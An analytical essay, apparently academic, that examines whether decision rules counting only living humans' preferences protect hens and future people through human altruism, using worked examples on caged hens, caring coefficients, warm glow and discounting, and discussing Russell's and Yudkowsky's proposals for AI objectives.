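# Protecting animals and future people through the altruistic preferences of living humans

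## The reply and the decision rule it defends

Public authorities, economists and designers of artificial intelligence all need ways to turn many people's wishes into one decision. Many of the rules they use count only the preferences of living humans. The resulting decisions can help or hurt animals and people not yet born, whose own wishes are not counted. Critics object that this leaves them without protection. Defenders reply that living humans care about animals and future people, and that the rules count this care along with everything else humans want.

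Suppose a region of one million adults must choose between keeping laying hens in cages and keeping them in roomier barns. Hens live better in barns, but cages make eggs cheaper, saving each adult $20 a year. The authority that decides adds up what each option is worth to the region's humans, using money to measure the strength of their preferences. Cages are worth $20 million a year. Some residents never think about hens and a few would pay a lot to help them, but the average adult would pay $15 a year for the hens to be better housed. Barns are therefore worth $15 million a year, so the authority chooses cages. If the average were $25, it would choose barns, even though a cage would make the hens suffer just as much in both cases.

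In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Russell (2019) uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, arbitrarily far into the future. He explains the term with a test in which a person watches two films, each describing in full a future life they might lead, and says which they prefer, if either. Read strictly, the test would miss much of what matters to the hens, since a life in which hens suffer out of sight can look the same on film as one in which they don't, so the reply needs the wider sense.

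The *base* is the set of individuals whose preferences the rule counts directly, here living humans. Its members have *direct standing*, meaning that the rule counts their own interests or preferences whether or not anyone else cares about them. A hermit whom nobody likes has direct standing, but a hen does not. The authority considers her interests only by the *indirect route*, which counts a being's interests only so far as members of the base have preferences about how it fares. A being is *voiceless* if it has interests but the rule does not count its own preferences. The term implies nothing about the being's mind, so a hen that plainly prefers a perch to a wire floor is voiceless, as is a person who will be born in 2150.

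### The argument in steps

Set out in full, the reply runs like this:

1. The rule counts the preferences of living humans, and only those.
2. Those preferences include preferences about how animals and descendants fare.
3. These preferences are strong enough, and enough people have them, to give animals and descendants enough protection.
4. Direct standing would give such beings more weight than people think right.
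5. So the rule needs no amendment.

The first premise describes the rule, and premise 2 is easy to grant, though people who think that economists' "utility" means self-interest sometimes resist it. *What is the general welfare*, a paper on the foundations of welfare economics, answers the economist Amartya Sen, whom it reads as taking utilitarianism to presume self-centred people. The economic concept of utility puts no restriction on what individuals want. One person may think that future generations and other forms of life should count when society measures its welfare, and another may think they shouldn't. A third may favour discrimination against some group of people. Without a restriction, hostility towards people counts as well as concern for hens, and a defender of the reply has to address that problem.

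The argument depends most on premise 3. A survey cannot settle this premise because the premise includes the word "enough," and how much is enough is not something a survey can determine.

A defender who drops premise 3 and relies only on premise 4 no longer answers the critic, who worries that people give hens too little weight. Under premise 4, the right weight for hens is whatever weight people give them, however small. "Enough" then means "as much as people now give", which makes the reply true by definition, so no evidence of human indifference could count against it.

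### Who has made the reply

One early version comes from a dispute about how to set discount rates. A discount rate is the percentage by which an analyst shrinks a future cost or benefit for each year until it occurs. Robinson (1990), in *Philosophical Origins of the Social Rate of Discount in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, notes that at 10 percent, the rate that United States federal agencies then had to use, a benefit a century away counts for less than one ten-thousandth of the same benefit today. The economist Arthur Pigou, writing in 1920, thought that people's preference for the present was irrational and that government should correct for it, as "trustee for unborn generations as well as for its present citizens". A trustee looks after the beneficiary whether or not other people care, so Pigou's view gives unborn people something close to direct standing.

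Stephen Marglin rejected Pigou's position in 1963. In Robinson's account, Marglin thought it authoritarian because, on democratic principles, public policy should reflect only the time preferences of individual citizens. On this view, the unborn are not citizens, so they get what living citizens want to leave them.

Marglin and another economist, Otto Eckstein, argued that people have one set of preferences when they shop and save and another, more generous to the future, when they think about public projects. How much future people count depends heavily on how generous those preferences are. Robinson cites estimates of between 1 and 5 percent for a discount rate based only on people's own time preferences. At 5 percent, a benefit a century away counts for under 1 percent of what it would count for today, while at 1 percent it counts for about 37 percent. The weight given to people living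 a hundred years from now therefore varies nearly fiftyfold across these estimates, even though nothing about those people has changed.

The philosopher John Rawls, whom Robinson quotes, answered the charge of authoritarianism in 1971. He argued that a person can think democracy is the best form of government and still think a majority has decided wrongly about how much to save. He added that such a decision is more open to question because the people it injures are absent. That seems right, but it shows only that a democrat can reasonably hold Pigou's view, not that living citizens in fact leave the unborn too little.

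Saward (2006), in *Representation*, describes a 1996 argument in which the political theorist Robert Goodin reaches the indirect route by starting from nature's interests. Goodin claims that if natural objects have values that amount to interests, those interests deserve political representation just as any others do. Since a forest can't vote, he accepts an arrangement in which sympathetic humans carry nature's interests "encapsulated" within their own and represent both together. He concedes that nothing guarantees that people will take in nature's interests completely or represent them perfectly.

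This makes Goodin an odd ally for the reply. He recommends the indirect route as a way of getting nature represented, and his argument, as Saward reports it, doesn't suggest that more representation would be too much. Saward himself complains that Goodin makes the humans too passive, because people who speak for nature form their own picture of its interests rather than simply observing them. In the egg case, one resident may picture a happy hen outdoors, while another worries about foxes and pictures her in a warm, locked barn. The authority adds up what residents would pay for these different ideas of a happy hen.

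Russell gives the most compact statement of the reply, which he applies to animals. He proposes that a beneficial machine should have a single objective, the realisation of human preferences, and then asks whether animals' preferences should count too. He considers the question worth debating but unlikely to have much effect on the path forward for AI. He points out that human preferences already include terms for the well-being of animals. Asking the machine to attend to animals' own preferences as well would mean asking humans to build machines that care more about animals than humans do, which he thinks is a hard position to sustain. If people come to give animals much more weight, the machines will adapt.

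In an endnote to the passage, Russell argues that giving animals direct standing, by writing terms for them into the machine's objective, would either change nothing or be objectionable. If the weights on those terms match how much people care about animals, the machine behaves as it would without the terms. If the weights are higher, the machine overrides the people it was meant to serve. Russell also says that giving every living animal equal weight would be catastrophic, since Antarctic krill outnumber humans by fifty thousand to one and bacteria by a billion trillion to one.

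The "idle" half of the argument holds up, but the "objectionable" half assumes that the weight people now give animals is the right weight, which the critic disputes. People sometimes set up institutions, such as Pigou's trustee, that hold them to more concern than they feel on an ordinary day. Russell also applies the argument only to animals. He names the possibly vast number of people not yet born as perhaps the most important complication for any rule that treats everyone equally, but he does not offer living people's concern as the solution there.

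In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a goal for a future AI far more capable than any human. Coherent extrapolated volition is what living humans would want such an AI to do if they knew more, thought faster, had grown up further together and were more the people they wish they were. The AI would act on these improved wishes where they agree and leave the matter open where they conflict.

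The base is again humanity as it exists today, and Yudkowsky leaves the choice of whether to include others, such as chimpanzees, to those humans' *extrapolated* wishes, meaning what they would want after learning and thinking more. Animals therefore also depend on human concern here, but on the concern people would have after that extrapolation. A defender of this version can accept that people in the egg region are callous about hens and still say that the rule protects hens well.

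### Three meanings of "enough"

Between them, these writers promise to meet at least three different standards, and each standard leads to a different conclusion about the egg case.

Under **equal consideration of equal interests**, a standard Peter Singer made familiar in *Animal Liberation*, a given amount of pain counts the same whether a hen or a human feels it. Suppose moving to barns would do the hens as much good as $40 million a year would do the residents, though nobody knows how to measure this well. Equal consideration would then value the move at $40 million. The authority valued it at $15 million and, by this standard, chose wrongly. If residents had been willing to give up $25 each, the hens would have been moved to barns, but their interests would still have had too little weight. Had cages saved $30 per adult, the hens would have stayed in them, even though equal consideration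 would still have favored barns. Modest concern from many people can add up to a large total, but that total would match the hens' own stake only by luck.

Russell's krill example is not an objection to this standard. Equal consideration gives equal weight to equal interests, and a krill may have very slight interests or none. His arithmetic is an objection to giving every individual equal weight, a different proposal that few advocates for animals would want.

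**The weight people would endorse on reflection.** Suppose the residents visit a cage shed and a barn, learn what animal scientists know about pain in hens, and think it over for a month. They settle on $18 each. The authority's figure of $15 was therefore somewhat low, but $18 is still less than $20, so the cages stay with the residents' considered approval. People who think a hen's pain matters as much as a human's will find this standard far too easy to meet, while those who think weights have to come from human judgement, and that careful judgement is the best kind available, will doubt that the $40 million could have come from anywhere else.

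Reflection can also lead people to accept much stronger moral demands. Yudkowsky lists keeping chimpanzees in cages among the ordinary practices that people might come to see as crimes after more moral growth. If keeping hens in cages belongs on the same list, the residents' $18 is too low and a month was too short for their reflection.

**Safety from the worst treatment.** A decision rule meets this standard if it prevents the worst outcomes, such as severe suffering for a trivial gain or, for future people, a ruined planet. Suppose a third system packs hens so tightly that many die, and saves each adult one dollar more than ordinary cages do. Residents would give up $10 each to prevent it, so the authority rejects it. By this standard the hens have enough protection, even though they remain in cages. Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later account of Yudkowsky's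 proposal, similarly claims that most people would gain very little from hurting animals in a world with such an AI, so even a small group who strongly opposed it should be able to prevent it. That argument depends on the gain being small, whereas ordinary cages save each adult $20.

Critics who say that people care too little about hens need to specify what the care is too little for, such as giving hens equal consideration or keeping them safe. Defenders need to be equally specific. If a critic objects that hens' interests get unequal weight, a defender who replies that hardly anybody wants hens tortured has addressed only the hens' safety and has not answered the objection.

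The objection that human concern goes mostly to dogs, pandas and grandchildren requires different evidence under each standard. Under equal consideration, the critic only has to show that a hen's pain gets less weight than a dog's equal pain. Under reflective endorsement, the critic must also show that the favouritism would fade if people knew more and thought for longer, and it might not. Under safety, a preference for dogs does no harm by itself, so the critic must identify animals or future people whom human concern misses so completely that nothing protects them from the worst outcomes.

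## Which kinds of concern carry another being's interest

Premise 2 of the reply, that living humans have preferences about how animals and descendants fare, is harder to grant than it looked. People who say they care about hens may want the hens to suffer less, or want to feel that they have done their part, or just want to avoid looking at cages. The egg region's authority adds all of these together as dollars for barns. Strictly, only the wish for hens to suffer less is an *other-regarding preference*, a preference about how someone else fares, whether kind or cruel.

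A person's concern carries another being's interest if the person gets what they want exactly when that being fares better. We can call this the transmission test. For example, a preference about a hen passes if improvements in the hen's life, and nothing else, help satisfy it. A preference that fails can still help hens as long as improving their lives happens to be the easiest way to satisfy it.

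### Care, good intentions and warm glow

Concern for a being's own well-being carries that being's interest by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Altruism* describes altruism as the desire to benefit someone for that person's sake. In its example, a parent wants their young children to prosper long after the parent has died, and gives up money now to make that slightly more likely. The parent will never find out whether it worked and gets little satisfaction from hoping, so the desire has little to do with the parent's own feelings. Only the children's prosperity, decades later, would fulfil it. People can want the same for strangers who will be born in 2150.

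*Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom 2004) expresses purely altruistic concern as a function. Each person j has a private utility vⱼ, a number for how well j's life goes by j's own standards. A purely altruistic person i ranks outcomes by a function Uᵢ(v₁, …, vₙ), which rises with i's own private utility and never falls when someone else's rises. Person i cares about j's life only through vⱼ, so i can't want j to have something that j is better off without.

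Paternalistic concern is for what the carer thinks is good for the other, so it carries the other's interest only where the carer is right. The egg region's residents have conflicting ideas of what makes a hen happy, and because hens can't tell them which is right, every resident has to guess. Paternalism differs from the purer kind of concern in how the carer would respond to evidence. Someone who wants hens outdoors for the hens' sake would switch to barns on learning that outdoor hens did worse. If they would still insist on the outdoors because that is how hens ought to live, their preference doesn't depend on the hens' welfare.

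*Warm glow* is the good feeling of having helped. It is central to the theory of charity in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990), which assumes that givers are not indifferent between their own gifts and other people's. *Warm Glow, Good Feelings, and Contingent Valuation* (Bishop, 2018) separates the glow from the good done with two thought experiments about grizzly bears. In the first, a would-be donor cannot give, but a stranger gives the same amount instead, so the bears still get the extra protection. Whatever the would-be donor would pay for that outcome reflects a concern for bears. In the second, the donor gives and somebody else gives that much less, so the bears get nothing extra. Whatever the donor would still pay is warm glow, which does not carry the bears' interest at all.

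Bishop argues that valuation studies should count warm glow because the donor gains from giving. That seems right if the aim is to add up human benefits, but the donor's gain is no reason to think that the total protects bears.

Some evidence suggests that much stated concern is warm glow. Bishop describes a telephone survey around Vancouver by Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch, in which one group valued a long list of environmental services at $136 on average. When asked to divide that sum in stages, they allotted $14 to rescue equipment and staff. Another group, asked only about rescue equipment and staff, offered $123. Kahneman and Knetsch suggested that people were paying for moral satisfaction, which would explain why they offered about as much for a small part of the list as for all of it.

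Bishop finds little evidence for this explanation, because people show similar inconsistencies when they value ordinary private goods. Ottoni-Wilhelm, Vesterlund and Xie found in an experiment on giving that warm glow was weak and that altruism largely explained why people gave. So a defender of the reply doesn't have to concede that people are kind mostly to feel good about themselves, though a survey that reports only dollar amounts won't show how much of their kindness has that motive.

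Concern for future people is just as mixed. In *Contingent Valuation*, a chapter on surveys that ask people what they would pay for public goods, Carson and Hanemann consider people who would pay to preserve a national park for their children and grandchildren. Their model has one term for the park and another for the descendants' well-being, and protecting the park improves both. Care for the grandchildren's well-being carries the interest of at least those grandchildren. The wish for one's family line to continue does not carry descendants' interests, because it would be satisfied by miserable great-grandchildren who kept the family name but not by happy ones born to the neighbours.

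### Concealing a slaughterhouse

Suppose a slaughterhouse stands beside a main road, and people who pass it can hear the animals. Many of them would pay to make this stop. The town builds a high wall, moves deliveries to the middle of the night and persuades the local paper not to print photographs. This satisfies the people who wanted not to know about the killing, but the animals are no better off.

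Before the wall went up, these people would have been hard to tell from neighbours who wanted the animals to suffer less, since both groups would have signed the same petition. The second group gains nothing from the wall. They may even think it makes things worse, because people who would have complained now have nothing to complain about.

A neighbour might also see the wall, conclude wrongly that the slaughterhouse has closed, and be delighted. Peacock (2019), in *On Amartya Sen's concept of sympathy*, argues that on Sen's account such delight isn't sympathy. Sympathy relates one individual's welfare to another's, and this neighbour's welfare has risen only because of a false belief. In Russell's wide sense of "preference", the neighbour hasn't got what they wanted, which was for the animals to be safe. An authority that judged its work by asking residents how content they were would still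 count the wall as a success.

Concealment does the most damage where it is cheap. In one version of the egg case, the average adult would pay $25 for barns, which beats the $20 saving from cages. Suppose that $16 of the $25 reflects concern for the hens and $9 reflects a wish not to see caged hens from the road. Hedges around the cage sheds would satisfy that wish at a cost of $1 per adult. Cages with hedges would then be worth $28 (the $20 saving plus $9 for hiding the hens, minus $1 for the hedges), compared with $25 for barns. The authority would be applying its rule correctly if it chose the cages, and the hens would lose the barns.

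### Leaving wilderness alone

People also value species, landscapes and traditions, including ones they will never see. Economists call this *existence value*. Carson (2012) notes that a person may give something up to protect a wilderness that they, and perhaps everyone else, will never visit. People wouldn't ordinarily call that sacrifice selfish, but it isn't made out of concern for animals either.

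Bergstrom quotes a typical survey question about what a household would pay for a program that raises the whooping crane population by ten percent. The population could grow by that much while every crane in it lived worse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a student so devoted to James Joyce's *Ulysses* that he wants it to have readers for the novel's sake, without caring whether reading it does them any good. Some people may similarly want cranes to exist without caring how well the cranes live, and an admirer of bullfighting may care a good deal about the survival of the fighting bull as a breed.

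Suppose nature lovers pay to keep a valley untouched. They get everything they paid for, even though each winter some of the valley's deer starve and wolves kill others. Wardens then propose to dart the does with a contraceptive, so that the herd has fewer fawns and most of them survive. Many nature lovers would oppose this as meddling, and the authority would have to count their opposition against the plan. Their love of nature can therefore block something that would help the animals, whereas the wish not to know in the slaughterhouse town left the animals as they were.

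Defenders can answer that a wild valley is probably better for deer than a quarry. But nobody has a good way to weigh a fawn that starves in its first winter against a doe that lives for ten years, and the nature lovers' payments don't depend on the result. A more interesting answer is that living wild is part of what makes a deer's life go well. If so, the preference for untouched valleys comes much closer to passing the test. But this answer requires a theory of what is good for deer, which a survey of nature lovers can't provide.

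### Whether a moral conviction is a preference

Some residents oppose cages because they think cages are wrong. In *Rational Fools*, Sen (1977) distinguished two ways of caring about other people's suffering. A person acts from *sympathy* if hearing about the torture of others makes them sick, so that their own welfare falls with the victims'. *Commitment* means feeling no worse off but thinking the torture wrong and being ready to do something to stop it. Sen considered action from sympathy egoistic in an important sense, because relieving someone else's pain also relieves one's own. Commitment breaks the link that much economic theory assumes between what people choose and what is good for them.

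Peacock explains that one can tell them apart by asking whether the person would have made the same choice if they had expected it to leave them less well off. A committed person may end up better off, worse off or unaffected, because a choice is a commitment by virtue of the reason for it.

Suppose a pill could stop people minding about caged hens. It would solve the problem for a resident who objects only because the cages upset her. But a resident who thinks cages are cruel would not agree that they become acceptable once everyone has taken the pill, because her belief that cruelty is wrong doesn't depend on her being upset by it. If she is upset, it is because she holds that belief.

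The authority can still count her conviction, because she prefers barns in the wide sense of the word. In *Moral Commitments in Cost-Benefit Analysis*, Posner and Sunstein (2017) argue that government agencies are wrong to ignore such values, since people may care deeply about them and lose welfare when they go unprotected. This rationale fits sympathy better than commitment. Read strictly, it would give a lot of weight to a resident who lies awake over the hens and none to one who calmly thinks the cages unjust. To include the calm resident, the authority has to count what she would give up for barns, whether or not she would feel worse without them. It then risks what Sen called "definitional egoism", which treats whatever a person chooses as serving that person's own interest. Hart and Latacz-Lohmann trace the standard theory of demand for environmental goods to ideas that Sen described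 this way.

Even then, the amount she offers may not reflect what she believes. Suppose she thinks a hen's pain matters as much as her own, but offers only $30 a year because she has rent to pay and thinks egg producers should bear most of the cost. The authority would count her concern for hens as $30, which gives them much less weight than she thinks right. This is a problem for premise 4, the claim that direct standing would give hens more weight than people think right. The amounts people would pay don't establish that claim, because people can believe hens deserve more than they themselves are prepared to give.

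Sen proposed representing commitments as rankings of preference rankings. *Amartya Sen's commitments* (2012) gives the example of someone who wishes they liked vegetarian food more and may choose the vegetarian dish for that reason, even though they would enjoy the lamb. A resident might likewise wish she cared more about hens. The authority's sum includes the concern she has. Yudkowsky's proposal is based on what people would want if they were more the people they wished they were, so it might also give weight to the concern she wishes she had.

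Only some moral convictions carry another being's interest. The belief that hens should not suffer does, because it is satisfied only if hens suffer less. But a person who believes they must not take part in cruelty can live up to that belief by giving up eggs, whether or not any hen benefits. Bergstrom reports that when researchers went back to people who had said they would pay to restore animal populations, about 40 percent explained that they wanted to do their "fair share", which a person can do by paying even if the money achieves nothing.

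### Milgrom's case against counting sympathy

Cost-benefit analysis compares what people would pay for a project with what it costs. Milgrom (1993), in *Is Sympathy an Economic Value?*, argued that this analysis should exclude sympathy. As Bergstrom reports the argument, the right measure of benefit is the sum of private valuations, meaning what each person would pay for the benefit to themselves alone. Excluding sympathy could change the results a great deal. Bergstrom cites a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, in which respondents would pay on average about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as to reduce it for themselves.

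In Bergstrom's example, Alice and Bob are considering a larger apartment, with a study for her and a lounge for him. Each would pay $100 a month for their own room and $50 for the other to have theirs. The larger apartment costs an extra $250 a month. Splitting this equally would make both worse off, even though the amounts they would pay add up to $300. Each would pay $125 for a room worth $100, losing $25. Each also cares about the other's loss half as much as their own, so each would be $37.50 a month worse off.

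It is a mistake to count Alice's pleasure in Bob's lounge without also counting her concern about his rent. Counting both makes Bob's net gain or loss matter more to her, but it can't turn his loss into a gain. The private valuations, which add up to $200, give the right answer.

Concern for another being doesn't always carry that being's interest. Bergstrom shows that, among purely altruistic people, any project that passes the private test could leave everyone better off if the costs were suitably divided. Some projects that fail the test could too, because a person may gladly accept a loss that benefits someone they love.

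Hanemann rejected Milgrom's conclusion, arguing that a valuation with an altruistic motive is as legitimate as any other. The economist Michael Jones-Lee found a middle position. Someone who cares about other people's safety but not about their money counts the benefit to them but not their costs, so the right figure lies between the private total and the full one. *The Value of Human Life* relies on this "safety-focused" altruism to argue that agencies should count what people would pay to reduce risks to others.

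When the analyst leaves out Alice's $50 for the lounge, Bob's own $100 is still counted. Suppose the extra space is instead a run for Alice's hen. Alice would pay $50 a month for the hen to have it, the run adds $40 to the rent, and Alice has no other use for it. The private valuations total zero, so on this method she should refuse the run, although she and the hen would both be better off with it. Double counting can't justify this result, because the hen pays no rent that Alice could have overlooked, and the hen's benefit hasn't been counted even once. Leaving out sympathy therefore removes the indirect way of counting the interests of beings that can't speak for themselves.

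An analyst who agrees with Milgrom could avoid this by classifying the hen's comfort as a public good, like clean air, for which Alice has a private preference. Bergstrom's formula allows this classification because his private utilities depend on public goods as well as private consumption. But the hen's protection would then depend on how the analyst classifies Alice's $50, and Bergstrom finds private and altruistic values especially hard to separate when people value endangered species. Hanemann avoids this problem by treating motives as irrelevant, so he counts warm glow, the wish not to know, and any wish to see hens suffer along with real concern.

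If the authority ever gave hens their own entry in the sum, it would again risk double counting, because the residents' $15 million would be added to a benefit already included. Lusk and Norwood (2011) point out this risk for human altruism towards animals in general in *Animal Welfare Economics*.

Future people, like hens, can't answer surveys, so their interests enter the sum only through other people's sympathy. But like Bob, they will pay taxes. A grandparent who offers $50 for a park that the grandchildren will enjoy, without considering that they will also have to repay the loan for it, makes the same mistake that Alice made about Bob's rent.

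## How much weight human concern gives a voiceless being

Suppose everyone in the egg region cares about hens in a way that reflects the hens' interest. The authority still has to turn this care into a number. That number depends on how strongly people care, but also on how many people and hens there are.

Russell has a simple model with two people in it. Alice has some well-being of her own, which consists of things like food, warmth and safety. Her *utility*, which a machine working for her tries to increase, also includes some of Bob's well-being:

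Alice's utility = Alice's well-being + c × Bob's well-being

Alice's *caring coefficient* for Bob, c, is how much one unit of his well-being matters to her relative to one unit of her own. If c is 0.5, she would give up one unit to bring Bob more than two. If c is zero, she would let him starve if she gained anything by it, and if c is negative, she would like him to starve. Bob's utility has the same form, with his own coefficient. A machine that works for both of them maximises the sum of their utilities.

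If Bob's coefficient for Alice is 0.5 and hers for him is zero, Alice's well-being has a weight of 1 in her own utility and 0.5 in Bob's. Her *effective weight*, the total in the sum of their utilities, is therefore 1.5. Bob's effective weight is 1 because his well-being appears only in his own utility.

### Adding up over the base

*A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* extends the same kind of model to any number of beings by giving each one a coefficient for each of the others. In one example, a mother has a coefficient of 1/2 for her partner and for each of her children, and 1/10,000 for each stranger, which is just enough for her to sacrifice herself to save 10,000 strangers.

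In the version that the reply needs, only members of the base have utilities that go into the sum. If wⱼ is the well-being of being j, and cᵢⱼ is person i's coefficient for j, then person i's utility is

Uᵢ = wᵢ + Σⱼ cᵢⱼ wⱼ

where j runs over every other being that i might care about. Adding up these utilities over the base gives two formulas:

- The effective weight of a member of the base is 1 plus the sum of the other members' coefficients for them.
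- The effective weight of a voiceless being is the sum of the members' coefficients for it.

The 1 is what direct standing amounts to in this model.

If each of the 1,000 people in a village has a coefficient of 0.0005 for a particular hen, her effective weight is 0.5, half that of a hermit whom nobody likes. If each villager's coefficient were 0.002, her weight would be 2, and the authority would spare her a pain before it spared the hermit an equal one. So the indirect route doesn't always rank animals below people. But the hen's weight would fall to zero if the villagers lost interest in her, while the hermit's weight of 1 doesn't depend on their feelings.

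The same pain can also count very differently in two hens. Say the hen with a weight of 2 is famous, while only one villager has heard of a second hen and has a coefficient of 0.0005 for her. The famous hen's pain then counts 4,000 times as much. This ratio has no upper limit, because the second hen's weight can be arbitrarily close to zero. Some people are also far more popular than others, but every person has a weight of at least 1.

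The coefficients add up because one improvement in the hen's life satisfies everyone who cares about her. Bergstrom (1970), in *A Scandinavian Consensus Solution for Efficient Income Distribution Among Nonmalevolent Consumers*, made the same point about gifts. If A and B are benevolent towards C, a gift from A to C also benefits B, so C's income is like a public good for A and B.

This helps the defender a good deal. A voiceless being gets a weight of 1 when the average coefficient reaches one divided by the number of people, which is 0.001 in the village and one millionth in the egg region. The average adult in the egg region would pay $15 a year for barns that do the hens $40 million worth of good. If the whole $15 reflects concern for the hens, and a dollar does everyone the same good, the average coefficient is 15 divided by 40 million, or about one part in 2.7 million. Across a million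 people, that gives the hens an effective weight of 0.375. If each person would pay $40, the weight would be 1, even though every resident would still care far more about themselves than about any hen.

Concern this faint may never show in what people do on their own. The caring primer describes a country of 10 million rich people, with 10 million poor people outside it. The rich are 100 times wealthier, so $100 does a poor person about 100 times as much good as it does a rich one. A citizen with the same coefficient for everybody won't give $100 privately if that coefficient is below 1/100. Yet the same citizen would want a law that took $100 from every citizen and gave it to the poor, as long as the coefficient was above about one billionth. Likewise, someone who buys eggs from caged hens could have a coefficient for those hens far above one millionth, and an average coefficient of one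 millionth would be enough to give the hens a weight of 1. Shopping habits are therefore poor evidence that the effective weight is low, though they aren't evidence that it is high either.

### When concern runs out

The villagers' coefficient of 0.0005 implies a great deal of concern when there are many hens. If the village keeps 10,000 hens and each villager has that coefficient for every one of them, each villager's total concern for hens is 5. Each would then give up their own entire well-being to raise every hen's by a little over a fifth as much. Some people may care about hens this much, but a whole village would not.

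Suppose instead that each villager has a total concern of 0.1 to divide evenly among 10,000 hens, which gives a coefficient of 0.00001 for each hen. The coefficients of 1,000 villagers add up to an effective weight of 0.01 per hen, so the authority would let a hen suffer almost 100 units of pain to spare the hermit one.

With a cap like this, all the hens together have a weight of 100, however many there are. If the farms double their flocks, each hen's weight falls to 0.005. A plan that would hurt every hen equally then counts as no worse than before, even though it would hurt twice as many hens. To give each hen a weight of 1, the village would need ten people for every hen. The cap gives each rare animal more weight than each farmed one, and it could give each future person very little, since future people may greatly outnumber the living.

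One hen's fame would also reduce the weight of the others. If a television programme makes one hen famous and she attracts a fifth of the village's concern, her weight is 20 and the other 9,999 share the remaining 80. They get about 0.008 each, down from 0.01. The programme would help hens in general only if it made people care more in total.

Real concern probably lies between a fixed coefficient and a fixed total. The Vancouver survey looks more like evidence of a fixed total, since people offered about as much for one environmental service as for a long list. But many people would sincerely say that a second suffering hen is as bad as the first. Russell also allows for preferences that don't fit the linear formula. For example, some people may want to avoid severe inequalities in well-being even if that lowers total well-being. A villager with that preference might do more for the worst-off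 hens than any fixed coefficient implies.

### Popular people and double counting

In the sum of utilities, selfish Alice had a weight of 1.5 and kind Bob had a weight of 1. Russell expects some readers to find it grossly unfair that Bob should end up worse off just because he is nicer. He replies that Bob would be at peace with the outcome and would resist a transfer of resources from Alice to himself. For readers who find this unrealistic, he suggests thinking of Alice as Bob's newborn daughter.

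This reply doesn't hold in the model. Once the machine has found the division of resources that maximises the sum of their utilities, moving a little more from Alice to Bob leaves that sum practically unchanged, unless the machine has already given Alice everything. Alice is selfish, so the transfer lowers her utility. Bob's utility must therefore rise by about as much, which means he would welcome the transfer. Bob counts Alice's well-being half as much as his own, but the machine counts it one and a half times as much as his, because it adds his concern for her to the weight she already has.

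This double counting gives popular people an advantage that even their friends might not want them to have. It can also make everyone approve of something that leaves them worse off in total. In an example from *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications*, two parents consider buying an expensive toy that would add 10 to their child's well-being and take 9 from each of theirs. Neither parent cares about the other, but each has a coefficient of 1 for the child, so each counts the purchase as a net gain of 1. The child is selfish and also wants the toy. All three are therefore in favour, although their combined well-being would fall by 8.

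In the sum of utilities, the child's gain counts three times and outweighs the parents' losses by 30 to 18. If the parents were buying something for a hen they loved as much, her gain would count twice and would still outweigh their losses, by 20 to 18. Human concern can therefore give a voiceless being too much weight by the standard of equal consideration, as well as too little.

One solution is to exclude sympathy, as Milgrom does. Eden (2024), in *The Irrelevance of Intergenerational Altruism for Social Discounting*, reports that Ronald Dworkin and Itai Sher have also argued for ignoring other-regarding preferences in welfare analysis, especially those that express a moral concern for others. According to Eden, Debraj Ray responds that concern for one's descendants isn't obviously moral in this sense. Parents take pleasure in their children's happiness, and it is hard to see why that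 pleasure should count for less than any other.

For hens the cure is much worse than the disease. Suppose every villager has a coefficient of 0.002 for a popular neighbour, nobody cares about the hermit, and a hen again gets 0.0005 from each person. Their effective weights then depend on which preferences the village removes:

| | Remove nothing | Remove all concern for others | Remove only concern for other villagers |
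|---|---|---|---|
| Popular villager | about 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Hermit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Hen | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |

Removing all concern for others gives the villagers equal weight but leaves every voiceless being, including Alice's hen, with none. Removing only the villagers' concern for one another seems the obvious fix, since the hen counts only through people's concern for it.

But this repair raises a hen's weight relative to a person's. If each villager has a coefficient of 0.001 for every other villager and 0.0005 for the hen, a villager's full weight is about 2 and the hen's is 0.5, a quarter as much. Once the village stops counting villagers' concern for one another, a villager's weight falls to 1 and the hen's stays at 0.5. She now has half a villager's weight, although nobody has come to care more about her. Critics who want equal consideration may welcome the change, but it is awkward for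 a defender who relies on premise 4, that hens should have no more weight than people think right.

### Caring about someone's whole utility

So far, Bob has cared about Alice's food, warmth and safety, but not about whether things go well for the people and animals she loves. Fels and Zeckhauser (2008) argue in *Perfect and total altruism across the generations* that truly altruistic people would let others judge their own welfare, and so would care about others' total utility, including the part that comes from concern for someone else.

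This makes the model circular, since Alice's utility depends on Bob's and his depends on hers. The circularity isn't a problem when the coefficients are small. If each has a coefficient of 0.5 for the other's utility, an extra unit of well-being for Alice raises her utility by 1 and Bob's by 0.5. Bob's increase then raises hers by a further 0.25, which raises his by 0.125, and so on. The increases shrink quickly and total about 1.33 for her and 0.67 for him.

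Stronger concern can leave the model with no solution or more than one. *Games of Love and Hate*, a paper on people whose utilities depend on one another's, gives an example in which each person's utility is 1 plus the other's, which no two numbers can satisfy. In another example, each person's utility is the square root of the other's. Both utilities could then be 0 or both could be 1, so the model doesn't determine whether two people who love each other are both happy or both unhappy.

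In *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions*, Bergstrom (1999) uses the theory of matrices with a "dominant diagonal" to work out when there is exactly one answer. In the simplest case, each person's coefficients for everyone else's utility must add up to less than 1. The villagers meet this condition if each spreads a total concern of 0.1 evenly over the others.

Suppose the villagers care about one another's whole utility, and each also puts the usual weight of 0.0005 on the hen. Solving the equations multiplies everyone's weight by 1/0.9. A villager's weight is then about 1.11 and the hen's about 0.56, so she counts for exactly half as much as a villager. If the villagers cared only about one another's well-being, a villager's weight would be 1.1 and the hen's 0.5, or about 45 percent as much. The hen counts for more in the first case because people who care about a neighbour's whole utility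 also care indirectly about any hen that neighbour cares about.

When everyone is equally popular, caring about whole utilities removes the distortion that double counting causes between people and hens. But when some people are more popular than others, their affection for hens also gets more weight. If every villager has a coefficient of 0.002 for one neighbour's utility and nobody cares about the hermit's, the neighbour's hen gets about three times the weight of the hermit's hen, even if the two owners love their hens equally.

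### A chain of parents

Nobody has met the people who will be born ten generations from now, so concern for them may have to pass through the generations in between. Parents care about their children, who will care about their own children. Suppose each parent gives each child's utility a weight of a, people care about nobody else, and only one generation is alive today. A living person then gives each grandchild a weight of a × a, and each descendant n generations away a weight of aⁿ. If a is 0.4, a descendant ten generations away gets a weight of about 0.0001.

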